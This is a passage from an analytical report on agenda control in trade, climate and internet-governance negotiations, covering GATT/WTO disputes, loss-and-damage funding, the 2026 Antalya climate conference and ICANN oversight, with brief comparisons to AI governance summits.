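Two studies of India show how far such forecasts can be from the outcome. Chaudhuri, Goldberg and Jia (2006) modelled the effect of patents driving Indian versions of one family of antibiotics off the market. They estimated that the country would lose about $305 million a year, mostly through higher prices and less choice for patients. Duggan, Garthwaite and Goyal (2016) studied what happened after patents were introduced. When a medicine received a patent, its price rose by an average of only 3 to 6 per cent, and sales barely changed. The comparison isn't exact, because the earlier study assumed that every local version would vanish. But India had written a patent law that refused protection for minor changes to old drugs, so a government that fails to control the agenda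 can sometimes recover part of the loss when it implements the agreement.

### Who got to ask for a lower tariff

The power play was a single episode, but Joanne Gowa and Soo Yeon Kim studied a more routine source of agenda control in *An Exclusive Country Club* (2005). GATT members at first cut tariffs product by product, and the *principal supplier*, the country that sold the most of a product to the market in question, normally had the right to lead the bargaining over it. If the United States was Britain's largest foreign supplier of tractors, it asked Britain for a lower tariff on tractors and offered something in return. A smaller exporter also got the lower tariff, under the most-favoured-nation rule, but had no part in choosing tractors for negotiation. A country that was not the principal supplier of any product to any market had little chance of getting its own exports on the agenda.

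Gowa and Kim used records of trade between pairs of countries from 1950 to 1994 to test whether pairs of GATT members traded more than expected. They estimated expected trade with a *gravity model*, which uses factors such as the size of the two economies and the distance between them. They found a large effect only for trade among five members: the United States, Britain, Canada, France and West Germany. Most other members seemed to gain little. The trading blocs of the 1930s, which GATT was supposed to replace, still influenced who traded with whom.

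The result fits the idea that the bargaining rule favoured big exporters, but it doesn't isolate the rule's effect. Steinberg (2009) points out that most developing countries chose not to open their own markets, and that the large economies cared little about access to small ones. Countries that offered nothing could expect few of their requests to be granted under any procedure. But rich countries also kept much of their trade in farm products and clothing, which poor countries could have sold, outside the normal GATT rules.

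The main challenge concerns who counted as a member. Judith Goldstein, Douglas Rivers and Michael Tomz (2007) observed that many colonies and newly independent states had GATT rights and duties without having formally joined. Earlier studies had counted them as outsiders, which made members and supposed outsiders look alike and membership look worthless. After reclassifying these countries, Goldstein and her colleagues found that GATT had raised trade substantially, and for many more than five countries.

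That is a serious objection to the claim that hardly anyone else benefited, but a weaker one to the claim that the benefits were uneven. Also in 2007, Arvind Subramanian and Shang-Jin Wei found a very large overall effect on world trade, but mostly among industrial countries and hardly at all in sectors that negotiators had left protected. The number of winners depends on the method, but products that were never negotiated did badly under both approaches.

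### Medicines at Doha

In 2001 developing countries made gains on intellectual property, the subject on which they had lost most heavily. Thirty-nine drug companies had sued South Africa during an AIDS epidemic over a law meant to make medicines cheaper, but they dropped the case in April because of the bad publicity. African governments then asked the WTO's council on intellectual property for a special discussion of access to medicines. They had changed the question from how much protection inventors deserved to whether trade rules should stop a government from treating the sick.

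American officials found this harder to oppose after October, when letters containing anthrax killed several people in the United States and the government threatened to override the German company Bayer's patent on an antibiotic to get a lower price. In November, ministers meeting in Doha declared that the TRIPS agreement "does not and should not prevent" governments from protecting public health. They also confirmed that each government could choose its own grounds for licensing other manufacturers to make a patented medicine.

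*Reframing the Issue*, by John Odell and Susan Sell (2006), credits the outcome partly to the new description of the problem and partly to a coalition that held together. A third reason, consistent with Steinberg's theory, is that the countries asking for the declaration could block a new trade round. Rich countries wanted to launch one at Doha after failing to do so in Seattle two years earlier, and a launch needs everyone's consent.

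The victory was limited. The declaration mostly confirmed rights that governments already had on paper, though drug companies and American officials had been disputing them. It did not solve the problem of countries that had no factories to make the medicines. Members agreed on a procedure for these countries in 2003, but it was so cumbersome that only Rwanda used it to import a drug in the following decade.

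Kwa's interviews give a much worse picture of the same meeting. Before Seattle, a coalition led by India had submitted more than 100 proposals about problems with the existing agreements. Rich countries said they would address these only in a new round, which most developing countries did not want. One negotiator thought that without the attacks of 11 September, ministers would have accepted less than half of the obligations in the main Doha declaration.

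### The Singapore issues

At a 1996 conference in Singapore, ministers had agreed to study four subjects: investment, competition policy, government purchasing, and *trade facilitation* (simpler customs procedures). The EU and Japan wanted binding rules on all four. Many developing countries feared another agreement like TRIPS.

At Doha, India held out until ministers agreed that negotiations on the four Singapore issues would need a decision by "explicit consensus". Under the normal rule, a delegation that stays silent is counted as agreeing. The new phrase, along with a clarification from the conference's chair, meant that silence no longer counted as agreement on these issues, and gave each member the right to hold up talks on them until it was ready to join.

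On the last day of the Cancún conference in September 2003, the chair, Mexico's foreign minister Luis Ernesto Derbez, took up the four Singapore issues (investment, competition, government purchasing and trade facilitation) before agriculture. The EU offered to drop some of them, African and other poor countries refused to negotiate on any, and South Korea wanted to keep all four. Derbez closed the conference without reaching the subjects that many delegations cared about most. People still argue about whether this dispute caused the collapse or was just the first to come up. In 2004 members dropped all but trade facilitation from the round, and they reached an agreement on it in 2013.

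The rich countries could not repeat the power play to save the other three. By then, as Steinberg explains in his later article, the EC and the United States had signed trade agreements with dozens of countries, each with its own most-favoured-nation promise, so leaving the WTO would no longer shut those countries out. Developing countries had also learned to bundle their demands, so nobody could split a coalition by offering one member a concession on one subject.

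### Everyone's veto

Two members used to dominate the WTO's agenda, but now almost any member can block it. Wolfe and Ungphakorn distinguish the material power of a big market from the institutional power that the consensus rule gives any member willing to object. The figures below are theirs, except those for customs duties, which come from USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026).

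| Proposal | Support | Who objected |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint judges to the WTO's appeals body (early 2025) | 130 members | United States |
| Extend limits on fishing subsidies (December 2024) | All but two members | India, Indonesia |
| Add an agreement on investment to the WTO rulebook (2025) | 126 participants | India, with some support from South Africa and Türkiye |
| Keep the ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions (March 2026) | 164 members | Brazil, Türkiye |

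The ban on customs duties began in 1998 as a last-minute American proposal. One of Kwa's negotiators recalled that most developing countries opposed it but gave way until only Mexico and Pakistan were left, and then those two did too. Because the ban needed regular renewal, the consensus rule that had brought it in could also end it, and did so at the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) reports that the conference also closed without an overall declaration.

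Members dropped investment and two other subjects in 2004, but investment has come back in milder form as an agreement to make investing easier, which many developing countries support. India calls it an attempt to smuggle investment into a trade organisation, and blocked it again in Yaoundé. In *WTO's MC14 Ends in Deadlock, Exposes Deep Fault Lines*, Srivastava (2026), a former Indian trade official, thought that blocking the agreement had helped to defend the consensus system, but warned India against seeming to stand alone. Members also use consensus to stop discussions from starting. India has resisted talks on industrial policy and sustainability, arguing that older questions about development come first.

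Groups of WTO members now try to get around the veto. In October 2026 the United States criticised the WTO's Director-General for accepting the deposit of an agreement on electronic commerce that only some members had negotiated, while the EU defended her right to do so, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026). Decision-making is one of four subjects in the WTO's reform talks, but Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) reports that members agree on little beyond keeping consensus. At the end of November the Director-General said that no negotiating area had yet returned to substantive talks, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). The next ministerial conference is due in 2028.

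### What a threat to leave needs

Agenda control in trade was strongest around 1991, when two powers could credibly threaten to leave and take something valuable with them. By contrast, when the United States kept its distance from the UN Dialogue, the other governments lost nothing they already had. An exit like that weakens a forum but gives the departing country little control over what the rest discuss.

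The closest equivalent to market access in AI is access to advanced chips and frontier models. If Washington offered these only to countries that signed a whole package of AI rules, a government with no AI industry would face roughly the choice that developing countries faced at the end of the Uruguay Round. Washington has not done so, either through Pax Silica or its export programme. A threat to withhold access would be weaker against countries that could rely on Chinese chips or freely downloadable models, just as the American threat in trade talks weakened once smaller countries had their own trade agreements to fall back on.

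## What did agenda control do in climate negotiations?

Governments also decide by consensus in the UN climate talks, but by default, because they have never agreed on a voting rule. The talks take place under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a 1992 treaty whose parties meet almost every year at a conference known as a COP. The treaty required them to adopt rules of procedure at the first conference, in 1995. They could not settle how to vote, so they applied the rest of the draft rules and have done so ever since.

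UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996) includes two competing versions of the missing voting rule. Both let governments decide by a two-thirds majority after exhausting every effort at consensus, but one applied this to most matters and the other only to financial matters. The president of the second conference consulted governments and reported to the third that he had found eight positions (Chimutengwende (1997), in *Note by Mr. Chen Chimutengwende (Zimbabwe), President of the Conference*). One of his suggestions, which governments did not take up, was a seven-eighths majority. With all 171 parties voting, 22 governments could then have blocked a decision, but a single government could not.

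The treaty also requires consensus to adopt the rules, so a government that wants to keep its veto can block them. UNFCCC's *Agenda as adopted* (2026), for the 31st conference, still lists adoption of the rules as an item, along with a proposal by Papua New Guinea and Mexico to amend the treaty and allow votes as a last resort. Three-quarters of the parties can adopt an amendment when consensus fails, so in principle this one could pass over objections. But the agenda lists it as "held in abeyance", which means that it stays on the agenda without being discussed, and its opponents don't have to defeat it as long as that continues.

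### How an item gets on the agenda

The treaty's secretariat drafts a provisional agenda, with the agreement of the conference's president, and circulates it at least six weeks ahead. Any government can propose an item. On the opening day the conference adopts the agenda and can add, delete, defer or amend items. Because the conference has no voting rule, one government can block an item, and its sponsor can block any agenda that omits it. The conference cannot start its formal work until one of them gives way, so the president usually looks for a compromise the night before.

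Heads of delegation at the climate conference in Antalya, Türkiye, met until late on the night of 8 November 2026. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) lists what the conference's president, Murat Kurum, announced the next day.

| Proposed item | What happened to it | Where the subject can still come up |
|---|---|---|
| Tripling finance for adaptation (coping with the effects of climate change) | Left off for lack of consensus | Under other items |
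| Climate-related trade measures | Left off | A dialogue at the next talks in Bonn |
| Mountains and climate (two items) | Moved to consultations by the presidency | Research dialogues in 2027 and 2028 |
| Money for the Green Climate Fund | Left off | Existing items on the fund |
| Sustainable diets | Withdrawn by Comoros | No arrangement announced |
| Review of the treaty's financial arrangements | Deferred | The 2027 conference |
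| Treaty amendments from Russia and from Papua New Guinea | Held in abeyance | Nowhere in practice |

Consultations by the presidency are informal meetings that need not produce a text. They can be a polite way to drop a sponsor's proposal or a quick way to get it into the main decision.

In the climate negotiations, an unfinished item automatically returns at the next conference unless governments decide otherwise. The AI summits have no such rule. If they had, France would have needed the other governments' agreement to drop the work on severe-risk thresholds that ministers had begun in Seoul.

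### Public finance and trade measures

At the June 2025 climate talks in Bonn, a group of developing countries that includes India, China and Saudi Arabia asked for two new agenda items. One concerned Article 9.1 of the 2015 Paris Agreement, which obliges developed countries to provide money to developing ones. The other concerned trade restrictions that countries impose in the name of climate policy, chiefly the European Union's charge on carbon-intensive imports. Developed countries objected, and delegates argued for more than a day before adopting an agenda without either item.

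Before the November conference in Belém, Brazil, the same demands threatened another delay. The Brazilian presidency moved them, with two other disputed items, into its own consultations, and the conference opened on time. The conference's main decision set up a two-year work programme on climate finance that covers Article 9.1, and a series of dialogues on trade. This gave both subjects a regular place in the talks even though neither had become an agenda item. That probably made it easier to refuse a trade item in Antalya, since governments could point to the next dialogue. But governments can discuss the EU's charge in a dialogue without deciding anything about it.

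### From compensation to "loss and damage"

Funding to compensate for climate damage took much longer to become a formal agenda item. In 1991, while governments were drafting the UNFCCC, Vanuatu proposed an insurance pool on behalf of the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS). Industrialised countries would pay into the pool, which would compensate low-lying countries for losses from rising seas.

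AOSIS's *An Insurance mechanism for the consequences of sea level rise* (1991) sets out the formula, which borrowed from a 1963 convention on nuclear accidents. Each country's share of the total contributions would be the average of its share of the group's total national product and its share of the group's carbon dioxide emissions. No country would pay for at least ten years, and no island could claim until the sea had risen by agreed amounts.

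In December 1991 the pool was an annex to the negotiators' working text, in the square brackets that mark unsettled wording. The treaty of May 1992 did not directly include it, although the United Nations University sees it reflected in two articles. This defeat can therefore be traced in the documents.

The phrase "loss and damage" formally entered the talks in 2007, when governments meeting in Bali listed it as a subject under adaptation but did not define it. Vanhala and Hestbaek (2016), in *Framing Climate Change Loss and Damage in UNFCCC Negotiations*, asked why the idea took hold despite long opposition from the United States and others. They interviewed participants and analysed newsletters circulated at the talks between 2003 and 2013.

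In the newsletters until 2008, developing countries described the problem as harm, which pointed towards liability and compensation, while richer countries described it as risk and uncertainty, which pointed towards insurance and better preparation. *Strategic Ambiguity* (Vanhala 2016) explains that the language of risk draws attention away from who caused the damage. Governments that used it also tended to question whether the subject belonged in the climate talks, and suggested that it fit better under the UN's agreements on disaster risk.

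After 2008, a vaguer description, "loss and damage", replaced the two rival ones. Everyone could support work on it because each side could interpret the term in its own way. In 2013, governments meeting in Warsaw created an international mechanism for loss and damage. AOSIS had still been asking for a compensation component in 2012, but the mechanism collects knowledge, coordinates work and encourages support. It holds nobody accountable and promises no money, as Calliari points out in *Loss & Damage*.

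In 2015 some governments wanted to remove loss and damage from the Paris Agreement. It survived as Article 8, which calls for cooperation on matters such as early warning and insurance. In return, the United States and its allies insisted that the decision adopting the agreement specify that Article 8 "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation" (Lees 2016).

### The fund

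For the 2022 conference in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, Pakistan requested an agenda item on funding for loss and damage on behalf of the Group of 77 and China. Floods had devastated Pakistan that summer. The United States and the EU had opposed such funding a year earlier, but Egypt, as host, wanted it on the agenda. Negotiators argued over the item until the early hours of the opening day, according to Eco-Business' *COP27*.

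They accepted it with a condition, which the Egyptian president of the conference, Sameh Shoukry, read out at the opening. The results would rest on cooperation and would "not involve liability or compensation", as ThePrint reported. He expected a decision by 2024. Two weeks later he proposed a draft creating a fund, and governments adopted it. Getting money onto the agenda seems to have been much of the difficulty in this case, since governments had discussed loss and damage for years without discussing money, but took only two weeks to agree on the principle once it was an item.

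| | Pool proposed in 1991 | Fund created in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Industrialised countries | Whoever chooses to |
| How much | A share fixed by wealth and emissions | Each contributor decides |
| What a payment means | Compensation for a loss | Support, with no admission of liability |

As the last two rows show, island states gave up a formula that would have made payments compulsory and higher for bigger polluters, which would also have given rich countries a reason to cut emissions. Contributions to the fund are voluntary, so its size depends on donors. By November 2025, when the fund invited its first requests for money, governments had pledged somewhat under $800 million and had not yet paid all of it. The first round offered $250 million. The economists Anil Markandya and Mikel González-Eguino had estimated that developing countries' unavoided losses would reach $290–580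 billion a year by 2030.

Vulnerable countries gained a mechanism, an article and a fund from the new wording, but very little money so far. They would not necessarily have done better by holding out for liability, because the richest countries could have blocked that indefinitely.

The vaguer language may not fully explain the outcome. In Calliari's analysis, the demand for compensation gave developing countries much of their influence, right up to the inclusion of Article 8. Both explanations can be true. Rich countries had more reason to accept a harmless-looking article if it came with a sentence ruling out liability, and nobody would have wanted that sentence unless liability had seemed a real possibility.

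The exclusion also applied to only one forum. Vanuatu, which had presented the original scheme, led a campaign for the UN General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice what states owe one another over climate change. In July 2025 the court advised, in a non-binding opinion, that a state that breaches its obligations may owe reparations, including compensation, if the link between the breach and the damage is clear enough. That November's conference did not take up the opinion in its outcome, and Manila Observatory's *The Climate Justice Nexus of Loss and Damage and Just Transition* reports that critics noted this failure.

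### Why fossil fuels were missing

Burning fossil fuels is the main cause of climate change, yet the Paris Agreement does not mention fossil fuels. The 1992 treaty mentions them mainly where it calls for consideration for countries whose economies depend on them. Chimutengwende reported that in the 1990s some of those countries also asked for a reserved seat on the Bureau, the group of officers elected at each conference.

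In Glasgow in 2021, governments agreed for the first time in a conference decision to reduce coal power. India, with Chinese support, got "phase-out" weakened to "phase-down" in the final session. In Dubai in 2023, governments first used a cover decision, the political text that sums up a conference, to call for a transition away from fossil fuels. Earlier cover decisions may have lacked such a call because exporters kept the subject off the agenda, or because governments discussed it and disagreed.

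The Dubai breakthrough fits both explanations. The wording on fossil fuels appeared in the first global stocktake, a five-yearly review of progress created by the Paris Agreement. Exporters could hardly object to an item they had already accepted, and the review gave others an obvious place to raise fossil fuels, the main cause of climate change. This suggests that agenda control weakened once the subject had a place on the agenda. But renewable energy had also become much cheaper since 2015, and the host, the United Arab Emirates, was an oil exporter that wanted its conference to succeed, so some governments may just have become more willing to agree.

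The silence since Dubai is easier to interpret. At Belém, many governments campaigned openly for a plan to transition away from fossil fuels and others openly refused, so nobody needed to keep the subject hidden. The consensus rule still mattered, because it turned this disagreement into an outcome with no wording on the transition. The evidence is weaker for the decades before Glasgow, when anyone who considered proposing a phase-out could foresee the objection, as the school administrators in Springdale could.

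### No deal in Antalya

The 2026 conference split its leadership in an unusual way. Türkiye held the presidency, so Kurum presided over the plenary, while Australia's Chris Bowen was President of Negotiations. Their teams jointly proposed a cover decision, the Antalya Pact, which did not mention the transition away from fossil fuels and gave a large role to capturing carbon dioxide.

Russia and a group of oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia blocked any wording on fossil fuels. More than 130 parties, including the EU, the United Kingdom and many small island states, then refused to adopt a pact without such wording, according to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026). The conference ended on 22 November, two days late, and was the first since 2009 to end without a cover decision.

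Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU instead. They write for Third World Network, an advocacy organisation often critical of rich countries' positions. By their account, the EU claimed that 130 countries supported a plan on fossil fuels, but the African Group, the Arab Group and others, together more than 100 developing countries, did not back it. The UNFCCC has fewer than 200 parties, so the two counts cannot both be right. Some countries probably took a different position from a group they belonged to.

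If the higher count is correct, the governments that wanted the wording were close to the two-thirds majority required by the voting rule that the conference never adopted. But the conference decided by consensus, so even 190 supporters would not have been enough.

The earlier reasoning about take-it-or-leave-it offers suggests why governments that wanted action on fossil fuels would prefer no text at all. If they refused the pact, the Dubai wording would remain the latest that everyone had accepted, whereas adopting it would let exporters point to a newer text that left out fossil fuels and promoted carbon capture. Their fallback had improved since 2023, so an offer they might once have accepted was now worse than no agreement. Similarly, in AI governance, a government that cares about frontier safety may do better to keep citing Seoul than to sign a later declaration that drops the subject.

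Refusal had downsides too. Governments still agreed on 36 agenda items, by the presidency's count, but they failed to finish others, including a work programme on cutting emissions. They also reached no agreement on how the climate talks make decisions, and that item moved automatically to the next conference.

One developing-country negotiator suggested that Türkiye and Australia could issue their own declaration and reserve formal decisions for subjects everyone agreed on. As with the co-chairs' summary in Geneva, no government would have had to endorse the text.

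### Why negotiators let some chairs write the text

The 2009 climate conference in Copenhagen was the last to end without a cover decision. The 2015 conference in Paris produced a treaty. *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?* (Walker and Biedenkopf, 2020) compares the two because the same governments were pursuing a global climate agreement under the same consensus rule, but the chairs behaved very differently. The study draws on 31 interviews, mostly with climate negotiators, checked against official documents, insiders' accounts and earlier research.

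A chair's formal powers are only procedural, so a chair needs governments' permission to draft a compromise or move talks behind closed doors. Governments give that permission when they trust the chair. The study looked for three sources of trust: negotiators' belief that the chair was competent, that the process was fair, and that the chair wished them well.

The Danish presidency of the 2009 Copenhagen summit managed the negotiations badly. Officials in the prime minister's office had consulted secretly with a small group of mostly powerful countries, and *The Guardian* published a leaked draft on the second day. When the Danes later announced a compromise text, other governments rejected it without seeing it. One experienced negotiator considered the text balanced but thought nobody trusted the Danes by then. The prime minister, who took over as chair for the final days, did not know the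 procedures and even called for a vote, although the talks decide by consensus. Arguments over how to proceed took up a full day.

France sent its diplomats around the world for a year and promised "no surprises". It also gave jobs to some of the most difficult negotiators. Venezuela's Claudia Salerno, who had banged her nameplate on the desk in Copenhagen until her hand bled, ran the talks on the treaty's preamble. At the end of the first week, governments chose to work from a French draft of possible compromises instead of a long compilation of everyone's proposals. For the last two days they let France do nearly all the business in private.

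France used this trust to pursue its own aims. According to the interviews, it repeatedly chose the more ambitious of two options and aimed for the strongest text that no government would refuse. In the last hours, the United States objected that the word "shall" made rich countries' emissions targets binding. France called it a typing error and changed it to "should" without reopening the debate.

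This supports the rival to Tallberg's theory, which holds that chairs get their influence from trust. But it also shows a trusted chair acting as Tallberg expects a self-interested one to act. Walker and Biedenkopf accept that trust was only one cause. Between the two conferences, the United States and China had begun to cooperate on climate change, renewable energy had become cheaper, and governments had agreed to set their own targets rather than accept targets from others. Comparing only two conferences cannot show how much each factor contributed. Most of the interviews took place after people knew which conference had succeeded, and this may have made the French look fairer and the Danes more careless.

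Chatterjee and Kung report a similar loss of confidence at the Antalya talks. Several groups of developing countries had not heard from the presidency since 19 November, and delegates suspected that it was consulting only rich countries. No new draft appeared until the early hours of the final day. Since the exporters and the EU had incompatible demands, a more trusted presidency might well have failed too.

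The co-chairs of the 2027 UN Dialogue on AI face a similar problem, because they will need governments to agree on common understandings. A draft could fail just because a few powerful countries saw it first, even if its priorities were reasonable.

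## What did agenda control do in internet governance?

Governments have argued for more than twenty years over who should oversee the internet's names and addresses. Every device on the internet needs a number, called an IP address, so that data can reach it. People use names instead, such as those ending in .org or .ke, and the domain name system matches names to numbers. The system's master file, called the root zone, lists every valid ending. Whoever controls the file can add an ending or, in principle, delete one, which would stop websites and email addresses that use it from working.

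In 1998 the Clinton administration gave management of the internet's domain name system to the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a new private non-profit in California. *Power Plays in Global Internet Governance* (Carr, 2015) traces the choice to a wider policy of starting internet projects with government support and then passing them to the private sector. ICANN worked under an unpaid contract with the US Department of Commerce, which checked changes to the root zone before the company VeriSign distributed them.

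The system ran well, and even Carr, a critic of the system, calls ICANN extremely effective in technical terms. Other governments objected in principle to one government alone supervising ICANN, which allocates the domain endings that stand for countries. Those endings can matter a great deal to a new state or a separatist movement.

### The Tunis compromise

The dispute came to a head at the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Governments had called the summit mainly to discuss how communications technology could help development, but Ermert (2007), in *Internet Governance Forum To Return To Critical Internet Resources Issue*, recalls that the argument over names and addresses nearly made it fail. Between the two meetings, a UN expert group, the Working Group on Internet Governance, proposed the principle that "no single Government should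 have a pre-eminent role", which was widely understood to refer to the United States.

Negotiators settled the text of the World Summit on the Information Society's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005) just as the Tunis meeting began. CircleID's *Notes from Tunis*, written about half an hour later, reported that the United States and ICANN would keep control for now and that governments would go on talking under the United Nations. In the text, governments recognised that they should all have an equal role in governing the internet and that the existing arrangements "have worked effectively". They promised to start a process of "enhanced cooperation" among themselves but kept day-to-day technical matters out of it. Two later UN working groups on enhanced cooperation ended without agreed recommendations.

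The lasting result was the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly meeting where governments, companies, campaigners and technical experts discuss the internet. People in the field call this *multistakeholder* governance. Under the Tunis text, the Forum has no oversight function, replaces no existing body and cannot make binding decisions. The tenth of its twelve tasks is to discuss "critical Internet resources", the diplomatic term for names, addresses and the systems behind them.

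The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a civil-society network, published the view that the Forum owed its existence largely to civil society, and that the United States, the private sector and the Internet Society, a body of technical experts, had opposed it from the start. The United States therefore accepted a meeting it did not want but kept the contract. If the talks had failed, the contract would have continued, so the governments that disliked it had little to bargain with. The take-it-or-leave-it model predicts a small concession in that position, and the Forum was one, because it could discuss the subject but not decide it.

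### Who chose the Forum's subjects

The Forum still needed someone to turn its twelve tasks into a programme. At the first consultations, in February 2006, participants agreed that a smaller, closed group should prepare the meetings but disagreed about its form. The Group of 77 wanted separate bureaus for governments, the private sector and civil society. The UN Secretary-General instead appointed a single advisory group whose members met as equals. The figures below come from *The First Two Years*, the Forum's own record, edited by Doria and Kleinwächter.

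| Seats | Group of 77's proposal | Advisory group, May 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 20 | 22 |
| Business | 10 | 6 |
| Civil society | 10 | 7 |
| Internet technical bodies | No separate share | 10 |
| Media | No separate share | 1 |

Governments got almost the same share under both plans. The biggest difference was the ten seats for technical bodies. ICANN was among the organisations that nominated people for these seats, so it had a say in who would decide whether the Forum discussed ICANN. The regional balance also favoured rich countries, with 18 members from Western Europe, North America and a few other countries, 8 from Africa and 7 from Asia. The Forum's secretariat attributed this to history and to where the internet had grown first.

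The group chose four themes for the first meeting, held in Athens in autumn 2006. The Internet Governance Forum's *Background Report* (2006) lists them as openness, security, diversity and access. Governments had named critical internet resources in the mandate only a year earlier, but the group did not make them a theme. The diversity theme included domain names in other scripts, and one workshop dealt with managing the root zone, but critical internet resources had no main session.

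It is hard to say whether this was gatekeeping. The secretariat had asked people to name their top issues, and the answers stressed spam, cybercrime, privacy, languages and the cost of access, which gave it a reasonable basis for the four themes. But Russia had asked the Forum to discuss the management of names and addresses, and the people who ran the existing system had reason to prefer other subjects. The advisory group met in private, under a rule that forbade members to reveal who had said what, so there is no public record of anyone arguing to leave out names and addresses.

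### From Athens to Rio

The omission lasted one year. At a preparatory meeting in Geneva, governments that wanted more control over critical resources, including Brazil and China, sat together and spoke first, according to CircleID's *IGF Preparatory Meeting Geneva*. NIC.br's *Advisory group for Internet Governance Forum Meeting in Rio de Janeiro* reported widespread support for adding the theme by the consultations of May 2007. Ermert gave much of the credit to Brazil, which was to host the second meeting that November. As at the AI summits, hosting brought influence over the subject, although Brazil had to win over an advisory group that the hosts of AI summits don't have.

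Doria and Kleinwächter record that some contributors objected that the theme overlapped with the other four. Others said that the Forum should not reopen matters settled in Tunis or challenge the work of existing organisations, which would have left it little to discuss. Several favoured a broad definition that included technical standards, telecommunications networks and the links between them. This made ICANN one item among many, but the UN working group had used the same definition before the Forum existed, so its supporters had not invented it to protect ICANN.

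*Second Meeting of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF)*, the chairman's summary of the Rio meeting (Rezende, 2007), lists critical internet resources first among the five themes. The main session on this theme covered ICANN, the role of governments and oversight of the internet. NetChoice, an American industry group, complained from Rio that the theme had become a euphemism for "killing ICANN".

ICANN survived the discussion easily. Ermert had thought the subject might overshadow the whole meeting, but only 10 of the 84 side events dealt with it, compared with 19 on security. In the secretariat's judgement, the protection of children online attracted the most attention, followed by access for people without an internet connection. The secretariat had an interest in describing a harmonious meeting, but the count of events is consistent with its account. Campaigners against the American role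 gained a public session on a subject that the Forum had avoided in Athens, but no recommendation came out of it.

### Dubai, 2012

Governments that wanted a decision had to look elsewhere. The obvious place was the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that had organised the summit, because its members are states and can write treaties. In December 2012 it held a conference in Dubai to revise a 1988 telecommunications treaty. ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai with 89 countries having signed* reports that 151 member states attended.

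ITU normally works by consensus, but late in the conference the chair, Mohamed Al Ghanim of the United Arab Emirates, asked for "a sense of the room" on a resolution inviting governments to take up internet policy in ITU meetings. Delegates raised their nameplates, and he declared that the majority had adopted it. New Zealand, Sweden and Spain objected. The resolution was not binding, but it put internet policy on the agenda of a forum where companies and campaigners have no vote.

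Another clause, on states' access to telecommunications services, then passed in a formal vote by 77 to 33 with 8 abstentions, which ended any hope of a common text. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign the treaty, 89 signed and 55 did not, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WCIT Split After Split Vote On Internet Governance Resolution* (2012). The countries that did not sign included Kenya, Costa Rica and Colombia as well as the United States, the EU countries and Japan, so the split was not simply between rich and poor countries.

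The supporters of the new treaty won the vote but gained little from it. The countries that refused to sign stayed under the 1988 rules, and they included the United States, home to ICANN and most of the largest internet companies. The majority in Dubai had no threat comparable to the one that closed the Uruguay Round, so the other 55 countries lost very little by refusing.

### Two cyber groups

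Six years later, the same kind of disagreement produced two forums on one subject. Governments had used a series of small UN expert groups to discuss how states should behave in cyberspace, including what they should not attack. The group that met in 2016 and 2017 failed to agree on a report. In December 2018 Russia proposed a working group open to every member state, and the General Assembly created it by 119 votes to 46, with 14 abstentions. The United States proposed another expert group, limited to 25 countries, and the Assembly created that too, by 138 votes to 12, with 16 abstentions.

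The UN has 193 members, so at least 64 governments must have voted for both the open group and the expert group. They apparently did not see the two as rival visions, or did not want to choose between them. The open group offered a seat to states that had never had one, and the expert group offered continuity with earlier work.

Russia therefore gained a forum with more members and a mandate it had helped to write, but the rules stayed the same. Both groups adopted reports by consensus in 2021 that reaffirmed the voluntary norms governments had accepted in 2015. A second open group followed, in which any government could object to a particular company or campaign group taking part, and several did. In July 2025 its members, including the United States, agreed to replace it with a single permanent forum that kept the open format Russia had backed.

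### The end of the American contract

The change that Brazil and others had wanted in 2005 came mostly from outside the Forum. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how widely the agency monitored communications, including those of Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff. In March 2014 the US government announced that it intended to give up its role in ICANN. The following month Rousseff opened NETmundial, a meeting in São Paulo that, unlike the Forum, adopted a written statement of principles. The US government's contract with ICANN ended on 1 October 2016.

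In its announcement, the US government said it would reject any plan that handed its role to governments or to an intergovernmental organisation. Companies, technical experts, campaigners and government advisers then spent about two years writing a plan that met this condition. They had a good deal of freedom over the details, but the US government had already ruled out the alternative that many of its critics preferred. Its role was like that of the proposer in the bargaining model, except that it let others write the proposal within limits it had set in advance.

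In a 2007 statement that Ermert quotes, Brazilian campaigners and researchers asked for ICANN to be free from capture by commercial interests, from national laws and from the demands of its agreement with the US Commerce Department. Nine years later they had clearly got the last of these. But ICANN is still a California corporation subject to American law, and the companies that sell domain names still have a strong voice in it.

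### Did open participation widen the agenda or protect the arrangement?

The Forum's record gives some support to the view that open participation broadens an agenda. Robin Gross of the campaign group IP Justice told Ermert that disputes over intellectual property, which had got little attention at the summit, had a place in Rio. She explained that governments at the Forum do not have to negotiate binding texts. By the end of 2007, participants had also formed fourteen informal coalitions on subjects such as spam and an internet bill of rights. If Gross was right, though, some of the credit belongs to the Forum's lack of power, since governments have less reason to keep a subject out when no vote will be taken on it. A meeting of governments alone might have opened up in the same way if it could not decide anything.

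Carr argues that open participation mainly reinforces the power of those who set it up. She uses the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's idea of hegemony, in which a dominant group rules partly by getting others to accept its view of what is natural and good. In her account, American companies dominate the private-sector seats, and their interests have broadly matched their government's. Campaigners have little influence, but their presence makes the process look consultative. Because supporters link open participation with freedom and innovation, anyone who wants a larger role for governments seems to oppose freedom. Calling the subject "technical" also keeps political objections out, which is a clear case of framing by omission.

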